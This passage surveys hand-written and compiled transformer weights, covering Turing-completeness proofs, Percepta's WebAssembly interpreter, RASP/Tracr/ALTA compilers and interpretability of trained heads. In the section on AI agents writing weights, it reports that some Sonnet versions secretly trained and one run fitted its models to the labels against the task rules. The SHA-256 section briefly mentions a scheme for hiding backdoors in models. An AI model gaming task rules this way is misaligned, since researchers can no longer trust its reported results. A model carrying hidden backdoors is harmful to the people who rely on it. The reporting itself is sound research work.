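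This model uses rightmost unique-hard attention and a width on the order of $w^2$, so its weights depend on the length of the run. To keep the width fixed, Li and colleagues store numbers as layer-norm hashes, but then the model has to convert between hashes and binary digits. To write a number $v$ in binary, the model repeatedly halves it and rounds down. An attention head can do this if the key at each position $j$ is the hash of $2j$ and the query is the hash of $v - 1$. For $v = 5$, the query matches the key at $j = 2$ exactly. For $v = 4$, the query is the hash of 3, which lies between the hashes of 2 and 4, the keys at $j = 1$ and $j = 2$. It is closer to the hash of 4, because hashes of larger numbers are closer together, so the head again selects $j = 2$.

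However, a token from a fixed vocabulary cannot carry the halved number to the next step. Li and colleagues solve this either with continuous chain of thought, in which the model passes a vector to the next step along with the token, or with a recurrent layer below the attention layers. Whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width could be as efficient is an open question.

### Softmax, low precision and summaries

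Brösamle and Eckstein return to Turing machines, using softmax attention and low precision. Their transformer writes one token per machine step, plus the head's position in binary at regular intervals, so the total number of tokens still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Between these written positions, the model computes the current head position by adding up the latest moves, one layer at a time. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, as long as the width and depth grow logarithmically.

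Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that softmax transformers with completely fixed weights are Turing complete. Their model simulates a machine with counters, much like the two-register machine above. Such machines can be exponentially slower than Turing machines, so the model can need exponentially many tokens. Li and Wang (2026) keep the width, depth and precision constant, but their position encoding depends on the maximum amount of memory $s$. Each machine step takes about $s^\varepsilon$ tokens, and adding attention heads makes $\varepsilon$ smaller.

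| Construction | Machine | Attention | What has to grow | Tokens for $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Turing machine | hard | precision, like $\log t$ | order $t$ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Turing machine | hard | precision, like $\log t$ | order $t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Turing machine, through counters | softmax | precision, like $t$ | exponential in $t$ |
| Li and Wang | Turing machine | hard | period of the position encoding | order $t s^\varepsilon$ |
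| Brösamle and Eckstein | Turing machine | softmax | width and depth, like $\log t$ | order $t$ |
| Li and colleagues, tokens only | Word RAM | rightmost unique-hard | width, like $w^2$ | order $tw$ to $tw^2$ |
| Li and colleagues, with vectors or a recurrent layer | Word RAM | average-hard | precision, like $w$ | order $tw$ to $tw^2$ |

In all of these except Li and Wang's, the context grows with the running time, even if the program uses little memory. A second construction by Brösamle and Eckstein prevents this with summaries. The model regularly writes down the machine's state, tape and head positions, then continues from this summary alone. The context then grows only with the memory the program uses, and the width and depth grow logarithmically with the maximum memory. Summaries that come too often would take up most of the generated tokens, and ones that come too rarely would make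 the context long, so Brösamle and Eckstein make the length of each segment proportional to the length of the summary it starts from.

Trained models benefit from summaries too. A 12-layer model learned to imitate a Sudoku-solving algorithm from puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve without summaries. It then solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between 1 and 9 million tokens. A hard Sudoku takes more steps than an easy one but no more memory, so the segments stayed about as long as in training.

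### Percepta's program interpreter

In March 2026, the applied-AI company Percepta presented a transformer that runs ordinary computer programs. In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) describes how he and his colleagues wrote a WebAssembly interpreter into the model's weights. WebAssembly is a simple instruction set, and compilers can translate C and other languages into it. The model takes the program as part of its input and generates a record of the program's execution.

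The network is tiny, with seven layers, a residual stream of width 36 and 18 heads per layer, so each head has only two dimensions. An instruction takes at most five tokens, and the model generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) report runs of millions of steps.

To compute 3 + 5, the program puts 3 and 5 on a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end, and then adds them. The model writes the four bytes of 3, followed by a token recording that the stack has grown by one. It does the same for 5. The addition replaces two numbers with one, so the model writes the four bytes of 8 and a token recording that the stack has shrunk by one.

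A head with equal scores averages these changes, and multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives the current stack depth. Percepta's gated FFN can do this multiplication because it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\,v$, which equals $gv$ whenever $g$ is not negative.

Memory reads use the parabola code. (The post prints the key as $(2j, j^2)$, but the square needs a minus sign, since otherwise the last address would always score highest for a positive target.) Percepta's hard attention averages ties, so the key must also favour later writes. Two coordinates are enough for this. For a write to address $a$ at position $j$ and a target address $t$, one possible choice is

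$$q = (t,\ 1), \qquad k_j = \left(2a,\ -a^2 - \tfrac{1}{j}\right)$$

The recency term is smaller than the parabola's gap of 1, so the latest write to the right address always wins.

### Finding the best key on a convex hull

Each time a standard transformer generates a token, each attention head computes a score for every earlier token. Over a million tokens, that adds up to about 500 billion scores per head. Two-dimensional keys make most of this work unnecessary.

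Each key is a point in the plane, and the query is a direction. The key with the highest dot product is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, unless several keys tie, in which case at least one of them is a corner. The dot product rises and then falls from left to right along the upper edge of the hull, so a binary search can find the corner where it is highest.

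Suppose the keys are $(2a, -a^2)$ for addresses 1 to 10 and the target is address 7. Moving from address $a$ to $a + 1$ changes the score by $13 - 2a$. The search needs four comparisons:

| Addresses compared | Change in score | Target must be among |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | +3 | 6 to 10 |
| 8 and 9 | −3 | 6 to 8 |
| 6 and 7 | +1 | 7 and 8 |
| 7 and 8 | −1 | 7 |

Searching a million keys takes about 20 comparisons, so a run of a million tokens takes at most about 20 million comparisons per head, instead of 500 billion scores.

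The hull also discards old values. The recency term places earlier writes to an address directly below the latest one, so they cannot be on the hull's upper edge. The latest write to every address stays on that edge. When a new token arrives, the software adds its key to the hull and removes any points that are no longer corners.

The software computes the hard-attention head's output differently, but the result is the same. The model code in the post uses standard softmax attention, for which this lookup isn't exact. Tzamos suggests retrieving the $k$ highest-scoring keys from several nested hulls and applying softmax only to those keys. He also notes that the method extends to three dimensions but becomes less efficient in higher dimensions.

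### Independent attempts to reproduce it

The original post came without code or weights, but others soon tried to rebuild the model. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how the software architect Oskar Austegard and an AI agent did so in a day and a half. Their model has the same width and head size as the original, and a compiler sets its 964 parameters. It supports 12 instructions, compared with about 200 in WebAssembly. On every test program, including loops for multiplication and Fibonacci numbers, it produced the same trace as a conventional interpreter.

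They also tested the fast lookup separately. With 50,000 stored keys, it was 35 times as fast as scoring every key. They consider the term "convex hull" slightly misleading, because the speed comes from scores that rise to a single peak and then fall, not from having few points on the hull. This is right for the parabola code, where every address is a corner of the hull. The hull is still useful for keys in no particular order, because it puts the relevant ones in an order that binary search can use.

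This rebuild confirms that the memory reads, the instruction table and the lookup work together. It does not test the full instruction set or the speed of 30,000 tokens a second. Another project, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, describes a complete WebAssembly interpreter in which a compiler sets the weights. Attention fetches the operands, and gated FFNs do the arithmetic.

Percepta has since published its own code, which includes the convex-hull lookup and can compile a program directly into the weights. *mlx-transformer-vm*, a partial translation of this code to another software framework, reproduces the machine's design but cannot yet generate the weights.

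### Is it just an interpreter in disguise?

One objection to Percepta's model is that it is just an interpreter in an inconvenient form. A language model can already write a program, send it to a conventional interpreter and read the result, which is much faster. Percepta's model generates 30,000 tokens a second and uses five per instruction, so it executes 6,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor core executes billions.

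According to the documentation for oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, every memory read is a dot product followed by selecting the highest score, as in any hard-attention head. This is a good answer to the objection that the transformer is only for show. The model does run programs using attention and FFNs, which is all a proof of expressivity requires, but this doesn't show that running them this way is useful.

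Tzamos argues that a tool call hides the intermediate steps, whereas this model writes every step into its own context, where later tokens can refer to it. The advantage is limited, because a conventional interpreter can also print a record of its steps for a language model to read.

A stronger argument is that training could adjust a language model through the computation itself. Training needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights, and an external interpreter doesn't normally provide any. According to austegard.com, this is the case in which compiled weights would be worth having. But hard attention doesn't provide useful gradients for addresses either. A small change to a query usually leaves the selected position the same, so the gradient is zero. Choosing the highest-scoring token at each step has the same effect. A trainable version would need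 a smooth approximation such as softmax, and would lose the exactness that makes long runs reliable.

The fast lookup could be more useful than the interpreter, since it would speed up any model whose heads have two dimensions. Tzamos proposes training large models of this kind, perhaps to draft text quickly for a standard model to check, but leaves open how capable they would be. Amsel and colleagues proved that narrow heads are weak at matching vectors by similarity, which gives some reason to doubt these models' capability.

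## Hand-written weights compared with trained ones

Writing every matrix by hand is impractical for programs of more than a few steps. Compilers can generate the matrices instead, as they do for Percepta's interpreter and some of its reproductions. Most of this work goes back to the programming language RASP.

### From a program to weights

RASP moves information between positions with two operations. `select` compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as equality. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Together they describe one attention head. The FFN performs calculations on the variables at a single position.

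RASP had no compiler until 2023, when Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published *Tracr*. It gives each variable its own slot in the residual stream and writes the matrices that read and fill the slots. It stores a function of several variables as a full lookup table in the FFN, so the network quickly becomes too large.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, describe a later language and compiler that avoid this. An ALTA network stores only the rules that change a variable. It can also run loops, because all its layers share the same weights. One of their examples computes parity by passing a running result from left to right. Each position has four variables:

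| Variable | Starting value |
|---|---|
| `parity` | the input bit |
| `done` | 1 at the first position, 0 elsewhere |
| `idx` | the position's number |
| `idx_left` | the number of the position to the left (the first position points to itself) |

Both of the program's two heads use `idx_left` as the query and `idx` as the key. One copies the left neighbour's `parity` into an empty slot called `parity_left`, and the other copies `done` into `done_left`. If a position is not done but its left neighbour is, the FFN function then sets `parity` to the XOR of the two parities and `done` to 1.

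To compile a head, ALTA uses the one-hot address code. $W_Q$ reads the `idx_left` slot, $W_K$ reads the `idx` slot, and a multiplier of 100 makes softmax almost exactly hard. $W_V$ reads the `parity` slot and $W_O$ writes to `parity_left`. The FFN function becomes seven neurons:

| Neuron | Active when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 0 | `parity` changes to 1 |
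| 2 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 1 | `parity` changes to 0 |
| 3 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done` changes to 1 |
| 4 and 5 | `parity_left` is 0 (neuron 4) or 1 (neuron 5) | clears `parity_left` |
| 6 and 7 | `done_left` is 0 (neuron 6) or 1 (neuron 7) | clears `done_left` |

(The paper prints `done_left` instead of `parity_left` in the condition for neuron 5.) Each neuron tests its conditions the way a lookup-table neuron does. Its output weights are −1 for the old value and +1 for the new one. The case `parity_left` = 0 needs no neuron, because XOR with 0 changes nothing.

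For the input 101, the first layer changes only position 2, where neurons 1, 3, 5 and 7 are active and `parity` becomes 1. In the second layer, position 3 computes the XOR of 1 and 1. The final parities are 1, 1, 0, and the last one is the answer. An input of $n$ bits takes $n - 1$ layers.

The savings are much larger for complicated programs. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, but the FFN needs fewer than 2,000 neurons.

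### A hash function by hand

Compiled networks can still fail numerically, as the blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes. Its author wanted a transformer to compute SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, as part of a scheme for hiding backdoors in models. The author had already written the algorithm in RASP, but in networks compiled with Tracr, 0s and 1s became indistinguishable above about 400 tokens. SHA-256 works on blocks of 512 bits, so the author set the weights directly.

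The attention heads in this network use the circle code with 1,000 points. To shift a string of bits, $W_Q$ rotates each position's address by the required number of steps, and the head copies the bit it finds there. The scores of neighbouring addresses differ by 0.00002, so the network multiplies the keys by $10^{10}$. This raises the gap to about 197,000 before the division by the square root of the width, far above the gap of 104 at which 32-bit softmax gives lower-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. In bfloat16 the design would fail with any multiplier, because numbers just below 1 are 0.004 apart and neighbouring addresses would round to the same score.

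The ends of the string need separate treatment. Shifting "cafebeef" one place to the left gives "afebeeff", because the last position has no right neighbour and its query matches its own address best. An AND neuron combines each shifted string with a fixed mask of 0s and 1s to set the extra places to 0.

Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 rounds of XOR, AND and shifting, because a carry may have to pass through every bit. The finished program is 26,000 lines of Python and produces the correct hash of "hello world".

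### Transformers written by an AI agent

In November 2026, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave the job of writing weights to AI agents. They built on a blog post from the same month by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, who used the term "weight-space programming" for language models that read and edit weights. Mehta and colleagues added the requirement that people must be able to understand the result. They tested the method on 17 tasks before using it to model brain activity:

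| Task | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Add two five-digit numbers | 12345 + 67890 → 080235 |
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 12345 × 67890 → 0838102050 |
| Sort five digits | 31415 → 11345 |
| Count a digit in a string of ten | 3s in 3141592653 → 02 |
| Parity of up to 10 bits | 1011010 → 0 |
| Evaluate a logical expression | five bits joined by four operators |
| Linear interpolation from two points | (1, 5), (4, 11), x = 7 → 17 |
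| Reverse the order of three words | cat_dog_pig → pig_dog_cat |
| Greatest common divisor | 084, 036 → 012 |
| Decimal to binary | 042 → 00101010 |
| Edit distance of two eight-letter strings | abcdabcd, abddabca → 2 |
| Smallest prime factor | 03127 → 00053 |
| Rewrite a date | march 3rd 2021 → 2021-03-03 |
| Classify questions (TREC) | six types |
| Classify sentiment (SST-2) | positive or negative |
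| Detect paraphrases (MRPC) | yes or no |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | three possible relations between two sentences |

Each run began with a Python file that defined a small transformer, by default with three layers of width 64, and a function for setting its weights. The agent filled in the function, saw the accuracy on 200 examples, and revised its code 30 to 50 times. It could change the architecture and write in constants or lookup tables. It could not train anything or compute answers outside the network. Three Claude models of different sizes did every task twice:

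| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the 13 algorithmic tasks with 100% accuracy on hidden examples | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Parameters in the smallest model with 100% visible accuracy (median) | 166 | 41,600 | 100,000 |
| Hidden accuracy on question classification | 87.3% | 86.6% | 71.1% |

The agents usually found an accurate model early and spent the remaining revisions making it smaller. In the Opus runs, the average size fell from about 3,400 parameters to about 200.

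The language tasks were harder because no exact algorithm is known for them. Opus's models for these tasks had around 190,000 parameters. Its best sentiment model had one neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns and an attention layer that detects earlier words such as "not". On the paraphrase task, its models did worse than always giving the most common answer.

To check for hidden training, the researchers altered the task data and reran the code that sets the weights. The weights stayed the same in every Opus and Haiku version they could check. The weights changed in 84 of Sonnet's 1,341 versions, and the researchers excluded a run that had fitted its models to the labels.

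Several of Opus's models use the same address codes as the proofs. The word-reversal model scores positions the same way the parabola code does. The model for logical expressions places positions 30 degrees apart on a circle and rotates the query back one step to fetch the previous token. With a multiplier of 200, the previous token's score exceeds the next highest by $200(1 - \cos 30°)$, or about 27.

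The multiplication model uses softmax to multiply, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Let $b$ be a digit of the second number and $a_p$ the digit of the first number $A$ in the place worth $10^p$. The head gives that digit a score of $\ln(b \cdot 10^p)$. It also attends to a token with value zero, whose exponentiated score $S$ is about $10^{17}$. The head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_p b\,10^p\,a_p}{S + \sum_p b\,10^p} \approx \frac{bA}{S}$$

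Rescaling gives $bA$, and the second layer adds up these partial products. The results can reach $10^{10}$, which is too large for 32-bit floating-point numbers to store exactly, so the model needs 64-bit numbers.

### Rebuilding a model from 200 words

If a person can understand a model, a short description should be enough to rebuild it. For each task, Opus described its best model in at most 200 words. A new session then rebuilt the model twice from the description alone. The rebuilt models were perfect on all 13 algorithmic tasks and lost 1.4 percentage points on average on the language tasks.

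This accuracy is less informative than it seems, because sessions that received no description also wrote perfect models for the algorithmic tasks. Model sizes and errors show more clearly that the descriptions conveyed how the models work. On average, models rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the original, while models written without one had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models' errors were also more like the original's, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.51 for models written without a description.

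The tasks limit inputs to short lengths, so perfect scores do not show that the models would work on longer ones. Mehta and colleagues also note that the agents mostly combined textbook methods rather than inventing new ones. For example, one model finds the greatest common divisor with a version of Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly replacing $(A, B)$ with $(|A - B|, \min(A, B))$.

### Retrieval heads in trained models

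Trained models also contain heads that find earlier tokens and copy them. An attention map can suggest what a head does, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cautions that these maps show only correlations. Showing that a head matters requires an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers remove the head's output and measure what changes.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. This ability rose abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. Removing those heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced it. For larger models with FFNs, most of the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning was correlational.

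Another of their experiments tested the role of the previous-token head by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it. This change does the first layer's work in advance. As the hand-built design predicts, the abrupt rise then appeared in one-layer models, which normally do not show it, and came earlier in two-layer models.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch facts from long contexts. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They called a head a retrieval head if it often attended most strongly to the token the model was about to copy. Fewer than 5% of heads did this in any of the models they tested. Removing these heads made the models miss the sentence and invent answers, while removing the same number of other heads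 at random had little effect. Removing the retrieval heads also damaged chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model has to keep looking up the question and its own earlier steps.

### Reading a head from its weights

Researchers can work out how some heads behave without running the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* for the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, to learn how it joins the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as "sap" and "iens".

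At this layer, each position's vector is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$. If $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, $\sigma$ is the number that layer normalization divides by, and $b$ comes from the bias in the queries, the score before scaling is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^\top M\,(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

Multiplying this out gives six terms. A hand-built head normally needs only one or two of them. For example, a previous-token head compares positions and ignores the tokens. In GPT-2, four of the six contribute substantially:

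| Term | What it does in GPT-2's first layer |
|---|---|
| Token with token, $e_i^\top M e_j$ | finds pieces of the same word in some heads, and identical tokens in others |
| Position with position, $p_i^\top M p_j$ | rises and falls like a wave, and is high for nearby tokens |
| Bias with position, $b^\top p_j$ | rises steadily with $j$, so it favours recent tokens |
| Bias with token, $b^\top e_j$ | favours rare tokens in head 7 |

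The third term does the same job as the recency term that constructions add to break ties.

Head 7 is the clearest example of a head that joins word pieces. When the current token is "iens", out of a vocabulary of 50,257, "sap" and "Al" have the highest token-with-token scores, and they form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues also tested how well each head's scores identify pairs that are common in real text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and two other heads scored about 0.8, so several heads probably join word pieces.

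The weights also explain why many heads attend to the first token. Its position embedding has an unusually high variance, so layer normalization divides the token's score by a large number. The score is negative, so the division moves it closer to zero and above the other tokens' scores.

The method depends on learned position embeddings and query biases, which GPT-2 has but many newer models lack. Llama 3, for example, uses RoPE and no biases. Later layers are also harder, because their input is no longer a simple sum. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives Claude a problem of this kind. Claude receives weights from a four-layer model that predicts text one character at a time, and has to identify which of the model's 24 heads are induction heads. It may analyse the weights in Python but may not run any part of the network.

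### Where trained heads depart from the designs

Trained heads spread their attention over more tokens on long inputs, and they often perform several functions. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a large model that behave like induction heads on repeated text but also help with translation. When the input contains the same sentence in two languages, such a head attends to the word that should be translated next.

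Trained models also have redundant heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 heads, including previous-token and induction heads. Removing the heads that copy the name reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. Removing one head can therefore make it seem less important than it is. In a typical hand-written construction, removing the only head that fetches a token would break the computation.

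A single function can also be spread over many heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the split to minimize the number of pieces needed for each token. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average 205 of them were needed per token.

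In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. For example, one piece of $W_Q$ responds to certain forms of "to be", and together with a piece of $W_K$, it detects phrases such as "it is". Someone who studied one head at a time would see only part of this mechanism.

The split is still an incomplete account of the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces their method marked as necessary, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had already reached that level of error after about 8% to 12% of its training. But the pieces were accurate enough that the researchers could edit them by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions.

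### Do the constructions matter for real models?

Some researchers see hand-written weights as a guide to interpreting and improving trained models. Others object that these constructions rely on weights that training would never produce.

Induction heads are the best evidence for the first view. The hand-built design explains why a previous-token head has to come first, and it predicts what should happen if the architecture does that step itself. Allen-Zhu's short convolutions, which made one layer enough for a recall task, are consistent with this explanation.

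Constructions also provide test cases for interpretability methods. These methods are hard to check on a trained model because nobody knows the right answer, whereas the mechanism of a compiled model is known exactly. This was one of the main reasons for building Tracr. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from trained heads to programs. It uses a language model to write Python programs that imitate trained attention heads, then replaces the heads with the programs and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

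ALTA provides some of the best evidence for the second view. Transformers trained to compute the parity of strings of up to 20 bits handled some strings of 21 to 40 bits, but failed on any with more 1s than they had seen in training. They behaved as if they had counted the 1s and memorized whether each count is odd or even. The compiled networks made no errors at these lengths. On SCAN, the compiled network solved every example, using up to 512 layers. Trained models generalized poorly, and adding layers, up to 256 in the encoder and 256 in the decoder, did not help.

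A network that starts with the compiled weights might not keep them during training. Shaw and colleagues consider an FFN trained to reproduce the program's steps, with a penalty on large weights. If no training example uses a certain rule, changing that rule's weights does not affect the fit, so the penalty pushes them towards zero and the compiled weights are not stable. If the training data require every rule and every condition, the compiled weights are a local optimum, at least when only one weight changes at a time, but training may still not find it.

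The SHA transformer is a more extreme case. Its author calls the function practically impossible to learn by gradient descent, but doesn't report trying to train a transformer to compute it. Training can fail on simpler tasks too, as the uneven results on key-value lookup showed.

Failures like these can come from the training signal, even when the architecture can do the task. Shaw and colleagues also trained the FFN on every intermediate step of the parity program, while keeping the compiled attention weights. The network then worked on all the longer strings they tested when it found the left neighbour by relative position, but a version using absolute positions failed beyond 20 bits because it had not been trained on the later addresses. Both results matched the predictions they had made by deleting every rule that the training data did not require.

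The number of sequential steps may explain much of the disagreement. The step-by-step parity program has only 7 rules but needs almost as many layers as there are bits, while the counting program has 31 rules and needs one layer. Ordinary training produced behaviour like the counting program's. Training also produces induction heads and Brösamle's key-value lookup, which need only two attention layers each. A construction with few sequential steps therefore seems a more plausible guess about how a trained model works than one with many, even if the one with many has simpler rules.
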